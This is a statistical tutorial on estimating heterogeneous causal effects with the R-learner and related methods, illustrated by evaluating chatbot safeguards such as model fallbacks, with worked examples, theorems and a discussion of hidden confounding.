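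The U-learner divides each row's outcome residual by its treatment residual and regresses the ratio, (Y − m(X)) / (W − e(X)), on the covariates. The ratio averages exactly τ(X), but it varies widely when the treatment residual is small. In group A of the two-group example, the propensity is 0.1 and 69% of users have a good outcome. A user without the switch has a treatment residual of −0.1, so the ratio is −3.1 after a good outcome and +6.9 after a bad one, although the true effect is −0.1. Minimising the R-loss amounts to the same regression with each row weighted by the square of its treatment residual. The ratios for users without the switch then get a weight of 0.01, while those for switched users, which are 0.34 and −0.77, get 0.81. In Nie and Wager's simulations, the U-learner had large errors even after they stopped its propensity estimates from falling below 0.05.

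### Running the procedure on a log

On a log, the whole method takes five steps.

1. Split the users at random into 5 or 10 folds of about equal size, and put each row in its user's fold.
2. Set one fold aside. Train a model of the average outcome m and a model of the propensity e on the other folds, with whatever methods predict best. Use the two models to predict m and e for the rows in the fold set aside, and repeat for each fold.
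3. Subtract the predictions from the recorded outcomes and treatments to get the residuals.
4. Find the function τ that minimises the R-loss plus the penalty.
5. Try several penalties and several kinds of model for τ, and keep the one with the lowest R-loss on rows that did not help to fit it.

Step 2, cross-fitting, matters because a flexible model partly reproduces the noise in its own training rows. Suppose m̂ moved halfway from the true average towards each row's actual outcome. Every outcome residual would be half as large as it should be, and so would every estimated effect. With correct propensities, the estimates in the two-group example would be −0.05 and +0.10 instead of −0.10 and +0.20. Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each row's outcome with a model that wasn't trained on that row, so the prediction can't contain the row's noise.

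This is also the reason for splitting by user. On ChatGPT, one user's nine messages from an evening may be nine rows that share a single outcome. If the analyst assigns rows to folds at random, some of the nine will land in the training folds and others in the held-out fold. A flexible model can match them by the account's age, its history and the user's way of writing. Its prediction for a held-out row would then draw on that row's own outcome, and the residual would shrink as it does without cross-fitting. The propensity model has the same problem on Fable, where a fallback lasts for the rest of the conversation, so one message's treatment reveals the next one's.

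The split in step 5 should also keep each user's rows together. Otherwise, an effect function that has memorised individual users could perform best in the comparison. If colleagues share projects and affect one another's results, the analyst should keep the whole organisation in one fold. Even with these splits, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of users, because nine rows with a shared outcome are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

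Nie and Wager also used the R-loss to combine predictions from two existing methods, choosing the mixture with the lowest loss. In a simulated randomised experiment with 10,000 people and a smoothly varying effect, the mixture was more accurate than either method alone until the noise became very large.

### The two-group example by hand

In the two-group example, the propensity is 0.1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. Group A has 690 good outcomes out of 1,000 and group B has 460 out of 1,000, so m is 0.69 for A and 0.46 for B. Subtracting m from each outcome and the propensity from each treatment indicator gives the residuals.

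| | Users | Treatment residual | Mean outcome residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, switched | 100 | +0.9 | 0.60 − 0.69 = −0.09 |
| Group A, not switched | 900 | −0.1 | 0.70 − 0.69 = +0.01 |
| Group B, switched | 800 | +0.2 | 0.50 − 0.46 = +0.04 |
| Group B, not switched | 200 | −0.8 | 0.30 − 0.46 = −0.16 |

The effect that minimises the R-loss within a group is the sum of the products of the two residuals, divided by the sum of the squared treatment residuals. In group A, the products add up to 100 × 0.9 × (−0.09) + 900 × (−0.1) × 0.01 = −9, and the squares add up to 100 × 0.81 + 900 × 0.01 = 90, so the estimate is −9/90 = −0.10. In group B, the sums are 32 and 160, so the estimate is +0.20. Both estimates equal the true effects, as would a simple comparison within each group.

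Now suppose the analyst allows only one effect for everybody. Combining the sums from the two groups gives an estimate of (−9 + 32) / (90 + 160) = 0.092, whereas the true average effect is 0.05.

The R-loss weights the groups unequally. If we replace the outcome residual by (W − e)τ + ε, the average loss for a proposed effect t(x) becomes

average noise + average of e(x)(1 − e(x)) · (t(x) − τ(x))².

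The factor e(1 − e) is the average squared treatment residual at x. It is largest when the propensity is one half and shrinks towards zero as the propensity approaches zero or one. Here it is 0.09 in group A and 0.16 in group B, so group B gets 64% of the weight although it has half of the users. The weighted average effect is therefore 0.36 × (−0.10) + 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.092.

If τ can differ between the groups, the weights don't distort the estimates, because the best estimate for each group is its true effect. The weights matter when the fitted function is too simple. For example, a strong penalty on a small log pulls the estimates towards a constant, and that constant will be closer to the effect among users whose treatment was hard to predict. A manager who mistook 0.092 for the average effect would expect almost twice the true benefit from extending the switch to everyone.

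### Small errors in the first step

The hand calculation used the exact values of e and m. On a real log, both have to be estimated, and some of the estimates will be wrong. Small errors in these nuisance functions have no first-order effect on the R-learner's estimate of τ, a property called orthogonality.

Suppose that within one group the estimated propensity is e + d_e and the estimated average outcome is m + d_m. The treatment residual is then (W − e) − d_e, and the outcome residual is (W − e)τ + ε − d_m. When we multiply the two and take the average, any term that contains just one of the errors also contains W − e or ε, both of which average zero. Only the product of the errors survives. With v = e(1 − e), and with enough rows to ignore chance,

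fitted effect = (vτ + d_e d_m) / (v + d_e²).

In group A, v is 0.09 and τ is −0.10. If the propensity is too high by 0.05 and the average outcome by 0.04, the fitted effect is (−0.009 + 0.002) / (0.09 + 0.0025) = −0.076. Halving both errors brings it to −0.094. The bias falls from 0.024 to 0.006, about a quarter of what it was, because it depends on products of errors. The original errors do less damage in group B, where the fitted effect is 0.209 instead of 0.20, since v is larger there. (When propensities are tiny, v is tiny too, and the protection weakens.)

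Only the propensity error, d_e, can bias the estimate on its own. If d_e is zero, the formula gives exactly τ, however bad the model of the average outcome is. An analyst who knows the true propensities, as in a randomised experiment, therefore can't introduce bias through that model. If d_m is zero and d_e is not, the estimate shrinks slightly towards zero. In group A, an error of 0.05 in the propensity alone gives an estimate of −0.097.

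Regressing the raw outcomes on the treatment residuals, without a model of m, works on average if the propensities are exact. But leaving out m is the same as setting d_m to −0.69 in group A, and with a propensity error of 0.05 the fitted effect becomes −0.47. The analyst would report that the switch deprives nearly half of these users of a good outcome, when the true net figure is one in ten.

Errors also vary from user to user within a group, and the bias then depends on the average of d_e d_m. This average is small if the two models' errors are unrelated, which is less likely when both models use the same text. If neither detects an indirect way of expressing despair, both will be wrong about the same users, with propensities that are too low and expected outcomes that are too high. The product d_e d_m will be negative for all of these users, and the switch will look worse than it is.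 Checking each model's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

With only 1,000 users, chance matters more than any of these biases. The standard error in group A is about 0.05, twice the larger bias above. With 100,000 users like those in group A, the standard error would be about 0.005, and the bias would exceed it unless the nuisance estimates had also improved. The quasi-oracle guarantee specifies how quickly they must improve.

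### Several treatments or several outcomes

Nie and Wager sketch an extension to several treatments, which would be needed to estimate the effects of Fable's different responses to a flag. Each treatment gets its own 0/1 indicator, propensity and effect function. The loss multiplies each treatment residual by that treatment's effect and subtracts the sum of these products from the outcome residual. The analyst may want to add a penalty that keeps the estimated effects of related treatments, such as fallbacks to Opus 4.8 and to Opus 5, similar unless the data clearly show otherwise.

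A company may also care about two outcomes at once. At Uber, for example, rewards make customers more active but cost money. In *Heterogeneous Causal Learning for Effectiveness Optimization in User Marketing*, Zou, Du and colleagues (2020) subtracted λ times the cost from the benefit in each row and ran the R-learner on the result, adjusting λ to fit a budget. This works because the effect on a weighted sum of outcomes is the same weighted sum of the effects. For a safeguard, the combined outcome could be completed tasks minus λ times complaints. The company would have to decide how many completed tasks offset one complaint.

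### Fitting separate outcome models

A more obvious way to estimate τ(x) is to train one model to predict outcomes using the rows with the safeguard and another using the rows without it, then subtract the second prediction from the first. Statisticians call this the T-learner because it uses two models. It doesn't need a propensity, and in the two-group example it also gives −0.10 and +0.20.

With richer covariates, the T-learner can find effects that don't exist. Suppose a rare kind of user has a 40% rate of good outcomes whether or not the safeguard comes on, in a log where the overall rate is 60%. Only 20 of these users got the safeguard and 2,000 did not. The model trained on users who got the safeguard has so few of this kind that it will rely partly on other users, and it might predict 50%. The model trained on users who didn't get it correctly predicts 40%. The T-learner's estimate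 is the difference, a benefit of 10 percentage points.

Kennedy (2020) demonstrates the problem with a simulation in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. The propensity is 0.1 on one side of a line and 0.9 on the other. The outcome follows the same jagged curve with and without treatment, so the true effect is zero everywhere. Curves fitted separately to the treated and untreated points smooth the jagged parts differently because each group has more data in a different place, so their difference is a complicated curve instead of a flat line at zero. Across 500 simulations, methods that also used the propensity reduced the squared bias by a factor of 10 to 100.

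The T-learner also lacks orthogonality. If one of its two models is off by 4 points, the estimated effect is too, and halving that error only halves the bias.

Nie and Wager compared the methods in four kinds of simulated data, with 500 or 1,000 rows each. The R-learner stood out in two of them, where assignment was confounded and the effect was simple. In simulated randomised trials, all the methods did reasonably well. The T-learner did best where the outcomes with and without treatment followed unrelated patterns, so that fitting them together had no advantage. Nie and Wager consider that situation unusual in practice, but refusals might come close to it. If the model answers a coding request, the user's success depends on how hard the problem is for the model, whereas after a refusal it depends on whether the user has a colleague or another tool to turn to.

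An early version of the paper, Nie and Wager's *Learning Objectives for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2017), includes a test with images as covariates, which are closer than a short list of numbers to the free text in a chatbot's log. The treatment changed the angle of handwritten digits by 10 to 19 degrees, in a direction that depended on the digit, and some digits were four times as likely as others to receive the treatment. Neural networks estimated the effect from the image. The R-learner was typically off by about 4.5 degrees and the T-learner by about 10, which is as large as some of the effects. The S-learner, which trains a single network on the image and the treatment, was off by about 28.

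### The DR-learner

Kennedy's DR-learner combines outcome models with a propensity model. The name is short for "doubly robust". It needs three nuisance functions, which are the propensity and the mean outcomes with and without the safeguard, μ1 and μ0. From these the analyst computes a pseudo-outcome for each row,

φ = μ̂1(X) − μ̂0(X) + [(W − ê(X)) / (ê(X)(1 − ê(X)))] · (Y − μ̂(X)),

where μ̂(X) is the prediction for whichever treatment the user actually received. The first two terms are the T-learner's estimate. The last term corrects it by using how far the prediction missed, with a larger correction for users whose treatment was unlikely. The analyst then regresses φ on the covariates. Kennedy fits the propensity, the outcome models and the final regression on three separate samples, and can rotate their roles and average the results so that no data go to waste.

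The correction makes the bias a product of errors, as in the R-learner. Suppose that in group A the model for switched users predicts 4 points too high, the model for the others predicts 4 points too low, and the estimated propensity is again 0.05 too high. The T-learner would estimate −0.02 and miss most of the harm. The DR-learner's average would be −0.089.

Double robustness protects against more errors than orthogonality does. The DR-learner has no bias if either the propensity or both outcome models are exact. The R-learner needs an exact propensity, because an error in the propensity shrinks its estimates even when m is exact. An analyst who can predict outcomes very well but knows little about how a routing rule works would therefore do better with the DR-learner.

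Unlike the R-learner, the DR-learner weights all users equally, so it gives 0.05 in the two-group example if the analyst allows only one effect for everybody. It is therefore the better choice when a company wants a simple summary, such as the average effect for each type of account, while still adjusting for everything else in the log. However, the DR-learner is noisier. In group A, even with exact nuisance functions, the pseudo-outcome of a switched user is 3.9 after a good outcome and −6.1 after a bad one. The R-learner's weights limit the influence of such rows.

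The R-learner also relies less on the scarce rows where the safeguard came on. When a safeguard comes on in fewer than 5% of sessions, as Anthropic reported for Fable at launch, the DR-learner must estimate μ1 from that small and unusual share of the log. The R-learner instead needs only the average outcome m, which it can estimate from every row.

No method is best on every log. Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly (2026) note in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* that the ranking of methods depends on features of the data such as the sizes of the treated and untreated groups. Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* that the R-learner, like the T- and S-learners, can perform poorly when samples are small and the signal is weak.

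### A planted effect in voting records

These methods can rarely be checked on real data, because nobody knows the true τ(x). Nie and Wager therefore added a known effect to real data from an American experiment on whether paid phone calls persuade people to vote. Its organisers had randomised the calls separately by state and by how competitive the election was, so the chance of a call varied. Ignoring this variation makes a call appear to raise turnout by 4 percentage points. Accounting for it puts any effect below 1 percentage point in either direction, so Nie and Wager treated the real effect as zero.

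The full dataset has about 1.9 million people, of whom 59,264 were assigned a call. Nie and Wager kept all of these and a random selection of the others, for a total of 148,160 records. (An analyst can also drop untreated rows at random from a safeguard log, as long as e and m are estimated on the remaining data.) They then changed some of the recorded votes so that calls reduced turnout among people who had voted in 2000. The reduction grows with age, from about 17 percentage points at 25 to 25 points at 50. They added no effect for people who hadn't voted in 2000. They did not give the R-learner the true propensities, so it had to estimate them from 11 covariates such as age, state and county.

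Nie and Wager used boosting for the nuisance functions because it predicted both calls and votes better than the lasso did. They tried both methods for τ and chose the lasso, which had a slightly lower R-loss on held-out records (0.1781 against 0.1783). They compared the estimates with the planted effect only after making this choice. They also tested two methods that don't use the R-loss: a lasso that fits the outcome and the effect together in one linear model, and BART, which fits the outcome with a sum of many small trees. They gave BART the estimated propensity as an extra covariate.

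| Method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| R-learner, lasso for τ | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Single lasso | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| R-learner, boosting for τ | 1.23 | 3.5 |
| BART | 4.05 | 6.4 |

Predicting the same effect for everyone would have given a mean squared error of about 16 × 10⁻³, so all four methods captured much of the variation in the effect. The R-learner's advantage came from using a flexible method for the nuisance functions and a simple one for the effect. With boosting in both steps, the R-learner did worse than the single lasso, so forming residuals doesn't make up for a poor choice of model for τ.

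The held-out R-loss was lower for the better of the two R-learner fits, but only by 0.0002. Nearly all of the R-loss is noise in who votes, which is the same for both fits and cancels when we compare them. The rest is the squared error in τ weighted by e(1 − e), which is about 0.24 when two-fifths of the records are treated. The lasso's squared error was lower by 0.00076, and 0.24 times that is 0.00018, close to the gap Nie and Wager saw. An analyst of a safeguard log should therefore compare candidates by the difference in their R-losses on the same held-out users, and needs many thousands of users to measure it.

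The voting records were also an easier test than a safeguard log would be. The organisers had assigned the calls at random within each type of election, so every kind of voter might or might not be called, and voters' private circumstances could not affect who was.

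## The quasi-oracle guarantee and what it assumes

Nie and Wager proved a theorem about how quickly the R-learner's error shrinks as records accumulate. They compare a real analyst, who has to estimate the propensity e(x) and average outcome m(x), with an imagined one, the oracle, who knows both exactly for every kind of user. Under certain conditions, the real analyst's error in τ shrinks as fast as the oracle's, even if the estimates of e and m improve more slowly than the estimate of τ. The guarantee is called "quasi-oracle" because only the rates have to match. With any given number of records, the real analyst's error may be several times larger than the oracle's.

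In the two-group example, the oracle has each group's true propensity and overall rate of good outcomes, but it must still estimate the effects from the same log and with the same method as an analyst who lacks those values.

The oracle also uses only the variables that the company recorded. If a confounder such as loneliness is missing from the log, the oracle's estimate of the effect is biased, and an R-learner that matches the oracle has the same bias.

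### The theorem in symbols

The theorem bounds the regret, which is how much larger the expected R-loss of an estimate is than the smallest possible. For an estimate t(x), the regret is

R(t) = average of e(x)(1 − e(x)) · (t(x) − τ(x))².

Nie and Wager begin with a lemma (Lemma 2 in their 2019 draft) about two ways of scoring a candidate t on the log. The oracle scores it with the true e and m, and the real analyst scores it with estimates. Each score is the candidate's R-loss minus the R-loss of the best function within the same limit on complexity. The lemma shows that the two scores are close for all candidates at once. With high probability,

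|analyst's score − oracle's score| ≤ U · [ cᵖ · R^((1−p)/2) · aₙ² + ξₙ · R + sampling terms ].

Here aₙ is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the nuisance estimates, and ξₙ is the largest error of the propensity estimate at any x. R is the candidate's regret relative to that best function, c is the limit on complexity, p describes the class of functions the analyst searches, and U is a constant. The sampling terms come from chance and shrink as the log grows. The nuisance errors enter the first term squared because of orthogonality and cross-fitting.

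The theorem itself (Theorem 3) combines the lemma with an older result. Mendelson and Neeman had shown in 2010 that the oracle's score follows the true regret closely enough for penalised fitting to work. The analyst's score is close to the oracle's, so it follows the true regret almost as well, and a slightly heavier penalty makes up the difference. If aₙ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) and the other premises hold, the R-learner's estimate satisfies

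R(τ̂) = Õ( n^(−(1−2α)/(p+1−2α)) ).

The symbol Õ means that the regret shrinks at least this fast, ignoring constant factors and logarithms of n. The bound matches the sharpest one that Nie and Wager could cite for the oracle. The numbers p and α describe how complicated τ is, and the exponent does not depend on how complicated e and m are.

With α = 0 and p = 1/2, the regret shrinks like n^(−2/3). The typical error in τ is roughly the square root of the regret, so it shrinks like n^(−1/3).

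| Records | Nuisance error at the n^(−1/4) limit | Regret | Error in τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.002 |

With a million records, the estimated propensities and average outcomes can be off by about 3 percentage points while the estimated effect is off by about 1 percentage point. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they illustrate how the errors shrink rather than their size on a real log.

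The n^(−1/4) limit comes from the first term of the lemma. Nuisance errors matter most when they are concentrated on the users for whom the candidate is furthest from τ, so Nie and Wager multiply aₙ² by the largest error the candidate could have at any x. Under their assumptions, this largest error is about R^((1−p)/2). At a million records in the example, the largest error is about 0.1 and aₙ² is about 0.001, so their product is about 0.0001, which is as large as the regret. If the nuisance errors shrank more slowly, this term would exceed the oracle's regret and the proof would fail.

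Other methods may lack this property. The X-learner predicts each user's missing outcome with a model trained on the other group, then regresses the resulting differences on the covariates. Nie and Wager show that small nuisance errors can slow its convergence. Suppose that at a million records the model for treated users predicts 0.016 too high and the one for untreated users predicts 0.016 too low. Both errors are well within the 0.03 limit, but they raise the X-learner's estimate by 0.016 everywhere, which is more than the oracle's error of 0.01.

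### What the premises mean for a safeguard log

Nie and Wager assume that the records are independent draws from one population. Messages from the same user are not independent, so on a chatbot log n is closer to the number of users than to the number of messages. If a million messages come from 100,000 users, the error in the example is about 0.02 instead of 0.01. A log that spans a change in the classifier, such as the August 2026 update to Fable's biology safeguards, mixes two routing rules. The analyst should record the classifier's version as a covariate or analyse the two periods separately.

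The theorem also assumes no hidden confounding. The proof uses this assumption only to show that the noise averages zero for every combination of covariates and treatment. If we replace τ with the observational contrast, the noise averages zero by definition, so the theorem still holds, but it then describes how quickly the estimate approaches that contrast rather than the treatment effect. Kennedy points out that his DR-learner results also hold whether or not the causal assumptions do.

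The overlap assumption is that every propensity lies between η and 1 − η for a single constant η > 0. Without it, the regret could be small even if the estimate of τ were far off for users whose treatment was nearly certain, because the regret gives those users almost no weight. Even with overlap, the error implied by a given regret depends on the propensities. A regret of 0.0001 means a typical error of 0.02 if every propensity is 0.5, and of 0.033 if every propensity is 0.1. The proof of the lemma also relies on η, so a routing rule that diverts every virology question violates an assumption of the theorem as well as reducing its precision.

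Outcomes must be bounded. They always are when Y is 0 or 1, but a number of messages or minutes can be very large because a few users run agents for days. The analyst can cap such an outcome, but τ is then the effect on the capped outcome.

The theorem covers only one way of fitting τ, penalised kernel regression. A kernel is a formula for how similar two users are, given their covariates. The method estimates the effect for a user with covariates x by multiplying each logged user's similarity to x by a fitted weight and adding up the results. A penalty discourages effect functions that vary sharply. Every function in this class is also a weighted sum of fixed patterns, usually ordered from coarse to fine. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and the method penalises patterns with smaller eigenvalues more heavily.

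Nie and Wager assume that the patterns are uniformly bounded and that the j-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times j^(−1/p). With p = 1/2, the upper limit on the tenth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the limit on the first. A smaller p means a simpler class and a faster rate. An analyst of chat logs would first have to turn the text into a list of numbers, and p would depend on how they did this as well as on the kernel. The eigenvalues of the table of similarities between logged users give a rough idea of p.

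The number α measures how far τ may lie outside the kernel class. At α = 0, τ belongs to the class, and as α approaches 1/2, it can be almost any function. The theorem requires 2α < 1 − p, which is equivalent to requiring the regret exponent to exceed one half. The theorem therefore covers only effects that the oracle could learn faster than n^(−1/4). For logged data, this means the effect must change fairly gradually with the covariates. A novelist and a person in danger may type nearly the same words but react to a crisis message in opposite ways, and if the covariates barely distinguish them, τ changes abruptly between neighbouring values of x.

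The theorem requires the propensity estimate to become accurate at every x, though at no particular speed, and does not require this of m. The condition keeps the term ξₙ · R in the lemma small compared with the regret. On a safeguard log, the condition can fail even when the propensity estimate is accurate on average. Suppose the propensity jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 when a distress score passes a cut-off. A model that varies continuously with the score will be wrong by at least 0.35 next to the cut-off, however much data it has. A decision tree that puts the cut-off slightly too high will be wrong by 0.7 for the few scores between the true and estimated cut-offs. The company can avoid both errors by adding a covariate for whether the score passed the cut-off.

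Finally, the typical errors of both nuisance estimates must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). An analyst can't check this directly, because the log records whether a user got the safeguard, not how likely that was. In group A, even a perfect propensity model has a mean squared error of 0.09 on new users from chance alone, while a model whose propensities are off by 0.03 has an error of 0.0909. With enough held-out users, the analyst can tell which of two models is better, but not how far the better one is from the truth. A company that sets the propensities itself, by randomising part of the decision, knows e exactly and needs to worry only about the error in m.

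### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem describes how quickly the error shrinks, but it doesn't provide confidence intervals. An analyst who estimates that a switch lowers some users' success rate by 4 points can't use the theorem to tell whether the true effect might be zero.

Regret is also an average over users, so it can be low even when the errors for a small group are large. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, as in the example with a million records, an error of 30 percentage points for one user in a thousand would account for 0.00009 of it. The smoothness assumptions limit how sharply the error can spike, but the limit depends on constants that nobody knows for a real log. People in acute crisis are a small group in most logs, and they are the users for whom the company most needs accurate estimates.

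The theorem covers boosting and neural networks only for estimating e and m, and only if they meet the required rates. It does not cover fitting τ with either of them or with the lasso, which did best for τ on the voting records. The theorem's penalty is a formula from the proof, whereas analysts usually choose a penalty by cross-validation.

A company also can't use the theorem to work out how many users it needs, because the bound holds for large n and contains unknown constants. If the constant in the example were 5 instead of 1, reaching an error of 0.01 would take 125 million records instead of one million.

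### Guarantees for other methods

Foster and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, removed the restriction to kernels. Their procedure splits the data in half, estimates the nuisance functions on one half, and minimises an orthogonal loss on the other. It can use any learning algorithm in either step, as long as the algorithm's own error rate is known. For losses such as the R-loss, with overlap, they prove that

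squared error in τ ≤ constant × (error rate of the second step) + constant × (nuisance error)⁴.

The first term is the regret that would remain even if the nuisance estimates were exact. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) calls this kind of result a regret-transfer bound, because a small regret on the estimated loss carries over to the true loss.

The bound also relaxes the n^(−1/4) limit. In the example, the target for the squared error at a million records is 0.0001. A nuisance error of 0.1, raised to the fourth power, equals that target, so nuisance errors of 10 points would be tolerable, whereas Nie and Wager require about 3. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Foster and Syrgkanis generally measure nuisance errors in a way that gives more weight to large errors.

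Foster and Syrgkanis apply their results to neural networks and sparse linear models as well as kernels. The guarantee for neural networks assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, which ordinary training may not do. Boosting fits the framework only if someone supplies an error rate for it.

They also allow for a class of functions too simple to contain τ. If the class is convex, the estimate converges to the member with the lowest expected R-loss. If an analyst fits one constant effect in the two-group example, the estimate therefore converges to 0.092, the weighted average, not the true average of 0.05. Another of their theorems drops the overlap condition, but it bounds only the regret, and nuisance errors enter that bound squared instead of to the fourth power.

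Kennedy's theorem for the DR-learner uses a more powerful oracle, who sees both potential outcomes of every user and regresses the difference on the covariates. At any given x, the DR-learner's expected squared error is at most a constant times

oracle's squared error + (squared error of ê) × (squared errors of μ̂₁ and μ̂₀, added together).

This bound has two advantages. It applies at a particular x, provided that the nuisance estimates are good there and the final regression is reasonably stable. It also lets a good model compensate for a poor one. In the example, a propensity error of 0.05 and outcome errors of 0.2 multiply to 0.01, the same as the oracle's error. Foster and Syrgkanis's bound would square the outcome error on its own, giving 0.04.

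But the constant can be large. In Kennedy's proof, the product is multiplied by 2/ε², where ε is the smallest propensity the analyst allows. For ε = 0.05, this factor is 800. When the effect is known to be constant, the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends regressing residuals on residuals instead, which avoids dividing by the propensity.

Kennedy also analysed a version of the R-learner that estimates τ at each x by fitting polynomials to data from nearby users. It trains two propensity models on separate samples so that their errors are unrelated. It also makes the nuisance models less smooth than would be best for prediction. Their predictions are then noisier but less biased, which helps because the second step averages out much of the noise but can't remove the bias.

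The gain is a lower smoothness requirement, where smoothness is roughly the number of derivatives a function has. With 20 covariates and a very smooth effect (smoothness 40), estimating equally smooth e and m at the n^(−1/4) rate requires them to have a smoothness of 10. Kennedy's bound for the DR-learner requires about 6.7 (for e and the two outcome functions), and his local R-learner requires only 4.

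Conditions like these seem very unlikely to hold for a chat log with a thousand covariates, but the functions may be simple in another way, by depending on only a few of the covariates. With a million records and an effect that depends on one covariate, the n^(−1/4) condition allows e and the outcome functions to depend on about 145 covariates each, ignoring constants. Kennedy's condition for the DR-learner allows about 380.

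### Limits that no method can beat

Kennedy conjectured that the threshold for his local R-learner was the lowest possible. Kennedy, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation*, proved it. They derived the minimax rate, which is the fastest rate at which any estimator's worst-case error can shrink. Suppose that there are d covariates, that τ has smoothness γ, and that s is the average smoothness of the propensity and of the outcome without treatment. No estimator can match the oracle's rate in the worst case if

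s < (d/4) / (1 + d/(2γ)).

Below this threshold, the error at a given x shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(1 + d/(2γ) + d/(4s))). With 20 covariates and γ = 40, the threshold is 4. If s is only 2, the best possible error with a million records is about 0.025, compared with about 0.004 for the oracle, again ignoring constants.

The proof constructs two situations that produce nearly identical data. In the first, the safeguard helps users near x, and everyone there has an even chance of getting it. In the second, the safeguard does nothing, but the users near x fall into many tiny pockets, and in some of these pockets people are both more likely to get the safeguard and more likely to do well without it. The pockets are too small to detect at that sample size, so the treated users appear to benefit. The log records the covariates behind this confounding but has too few rows to correct for it.

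Nie and Wager's theorem is consistent with this result because it assumes accurate nuisance estimates. When e and m are too rough, no method can estimate them accurately enough for every function the analyst considers possible. An analyst who claims that a model of the routing rule meets the n^(−1/4) condition is therefore also claiming that the rule is simple enough to estimate at that rate.

A smooth average outcome, m, doesn't always make up for a rough propensity, e. Kennedy and colleagues also worked out the limits on accuracy when the analyst makes assumptions about m, as the R-learner does, instead of about the outcome without treatment. In that case, if m is smoother than e, the smoothness of e alone sets the limit. A company that knows its routing rule should give it to the analyst, because a better outcome model may not compensate for a poor estimate of the rule.

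Two papers from October 2026 extend these limits. Kennedy and colleagues' construction relied on covariates that never take certain values, so the difficulty might have been an artefact of those gaps. *Minimax rates for pointwise CATE estimation* (2026) shows that the same limit holds when the covariates are spread evenly. Liu and Neykov (2026), in *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation*, derived the limits for the whole effect function. The threshold is the same for the average error over all x. For the largest error at any x, the threshold shifts slightly and the error is multiplied by a power of log n. In the running example, that factor is about 2.4 at a million records, so bounding the error for every kind of user at once increases it surprisingly little in theory. A modified version of the local R-learner achieves these rates if the covariates have a suitable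 distribution.

The limits are milder if the analyst can assume more. *Transfer Learning of CATE with Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) proves that, within a kernel framework, an estimator can adapt to the complexity of the effect however complex the nuisance functions are. The estimator's error still depends on overlap, which determines how many records are effectively useful.

All of these results assume a particular structure, such as smoothness, and the best estimators exploit it. An analyst who trains a neural network on chat logs may know roughly how accurate it is but not why. *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments* (2026) describes a framework that Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2023 for this situation. The framework treats the nuisance estimates as black boxes with given error rates, and the goal is to find the smallest error that any method can guarantee.

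For a yes/no treatment with the same effect on everybody, *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) proves that double machine learning, which regresses cross-fitted outcome residuals on cross-fitted treatment residuals, achieves the best possible rate. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) finds that knowing the structure of the nuisance functions doesn't necessarily help. The worst-case error is the same for an analyst who knows that both are approximately sparse and linear as for one who knows only the error rates.

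Both papers give lower bounds for estimating a single number, but the bounds also apply to estimating a function τ(x), because a constant effect is a special case of a varying one. A method that beat the bounds for every τ(x) would also beat them for a constant, which is impossible. An analyst who knows only the error rates of the nuisance models therefore can't get a guarantee that beats these bounds by replacing the R-learner with a different second step. A better guarantee requires more accurate estimates of e and m, or requires the company to randomise some of its decisions and record the probabilities.

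## When the safeguard was assigned on information missing from the log

Better estimates of e(x) and m(x) can't help if the log lacks something that affected both who got the safeguard and how they fared. The R-learner still converges at the rate given by its theorem, but it converges to the observational contrast, which may have the opposite sign to the safeguard's effect. The analyst couldn't tell from the log that this had happened.

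### Robinson's identity without the causal assumption

Let r₁(x) be the mean recorded outcome of users at x who got the safeguard, and r₀(x) the mean for those who didn't. The observational contrast is Δ(x) = r₁(x) − r₀(x). Because W is either 0 or 1, the mean outcome for any combination of X and W is r₀(X) + WΔ(X). If ε is the amount by which a user's outcome differs from that mean, then

Y = r₀(X) + WΔ(X) + ε.

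The noise ε averages zero for every X and W because it is a deviation from an average. Subtracting m(X) as before gives

Y − m(X) = (W − e(X)) Δ(X) + ε.

This is Robinson's identity with Δ in place of τ, and the derivation assumes nothing about causes.

The function with the lowest expected R-loss is therefore Δ. The other premises of Nie and Wager's theorem, such as overlap and accurate nuisance estimates, concern only the recorded variables, so they can all hold while a confounder is missing. If they do, the R-learner and the oracle both converge to Δ rather than τ, at the same rate. The smoothness condition then also applies to Δ. If the missing confounder's influence changes abruptly from one kind of user to the next, Δ can be less smooth than τ, and the R-learner will converge more slowly.

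The total error has two parts:

τ̂(x) − τ(x) = [τ̂(x) − Δ(x)] + [Δ(x) − τ(x)].

Adding rows to the log shrinks the first bracket but not the second, which is the confounding bias and depends on the users and the routing rule.

Hidden factors can even make a log look more suitable for estimating effects than it is. If a company applies the safeguard to every user whose score passes a cut-off and then discards the scores, the recorded propensity in some group might be 0.3, well away from 0 and 1, although no user in that group had any chance of being treated differently.

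### A hidden crisis in group A

In group A of the two-group example, 10% of users are switched to a more careful model. Of these, 60% have a good outcome, compared with 70% of the others. So far, the example has assumed that chance alone decides who is switched, which makes the effect of the switch −10 points. Suppose instead that a fifth of the group is in a crisis that the log doesn't record. The crisis raises the chance of being switched from 2.5% to 40%, and it lowers the chance of a good outcome without the switch from 73% to 50.5%. The switch raises every user's chance of a good outcome by 5 points.

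| | Users | Switched | Good outcomes if all were switched | Good outcomes if none were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a crisis | 200 | 80 | 55.5% | 50.5% |
| Not in a crisis | 800 | 20 | 78% | 73% |
| All of group A | 1,000 | 100 | 73.5% | 68.5% |

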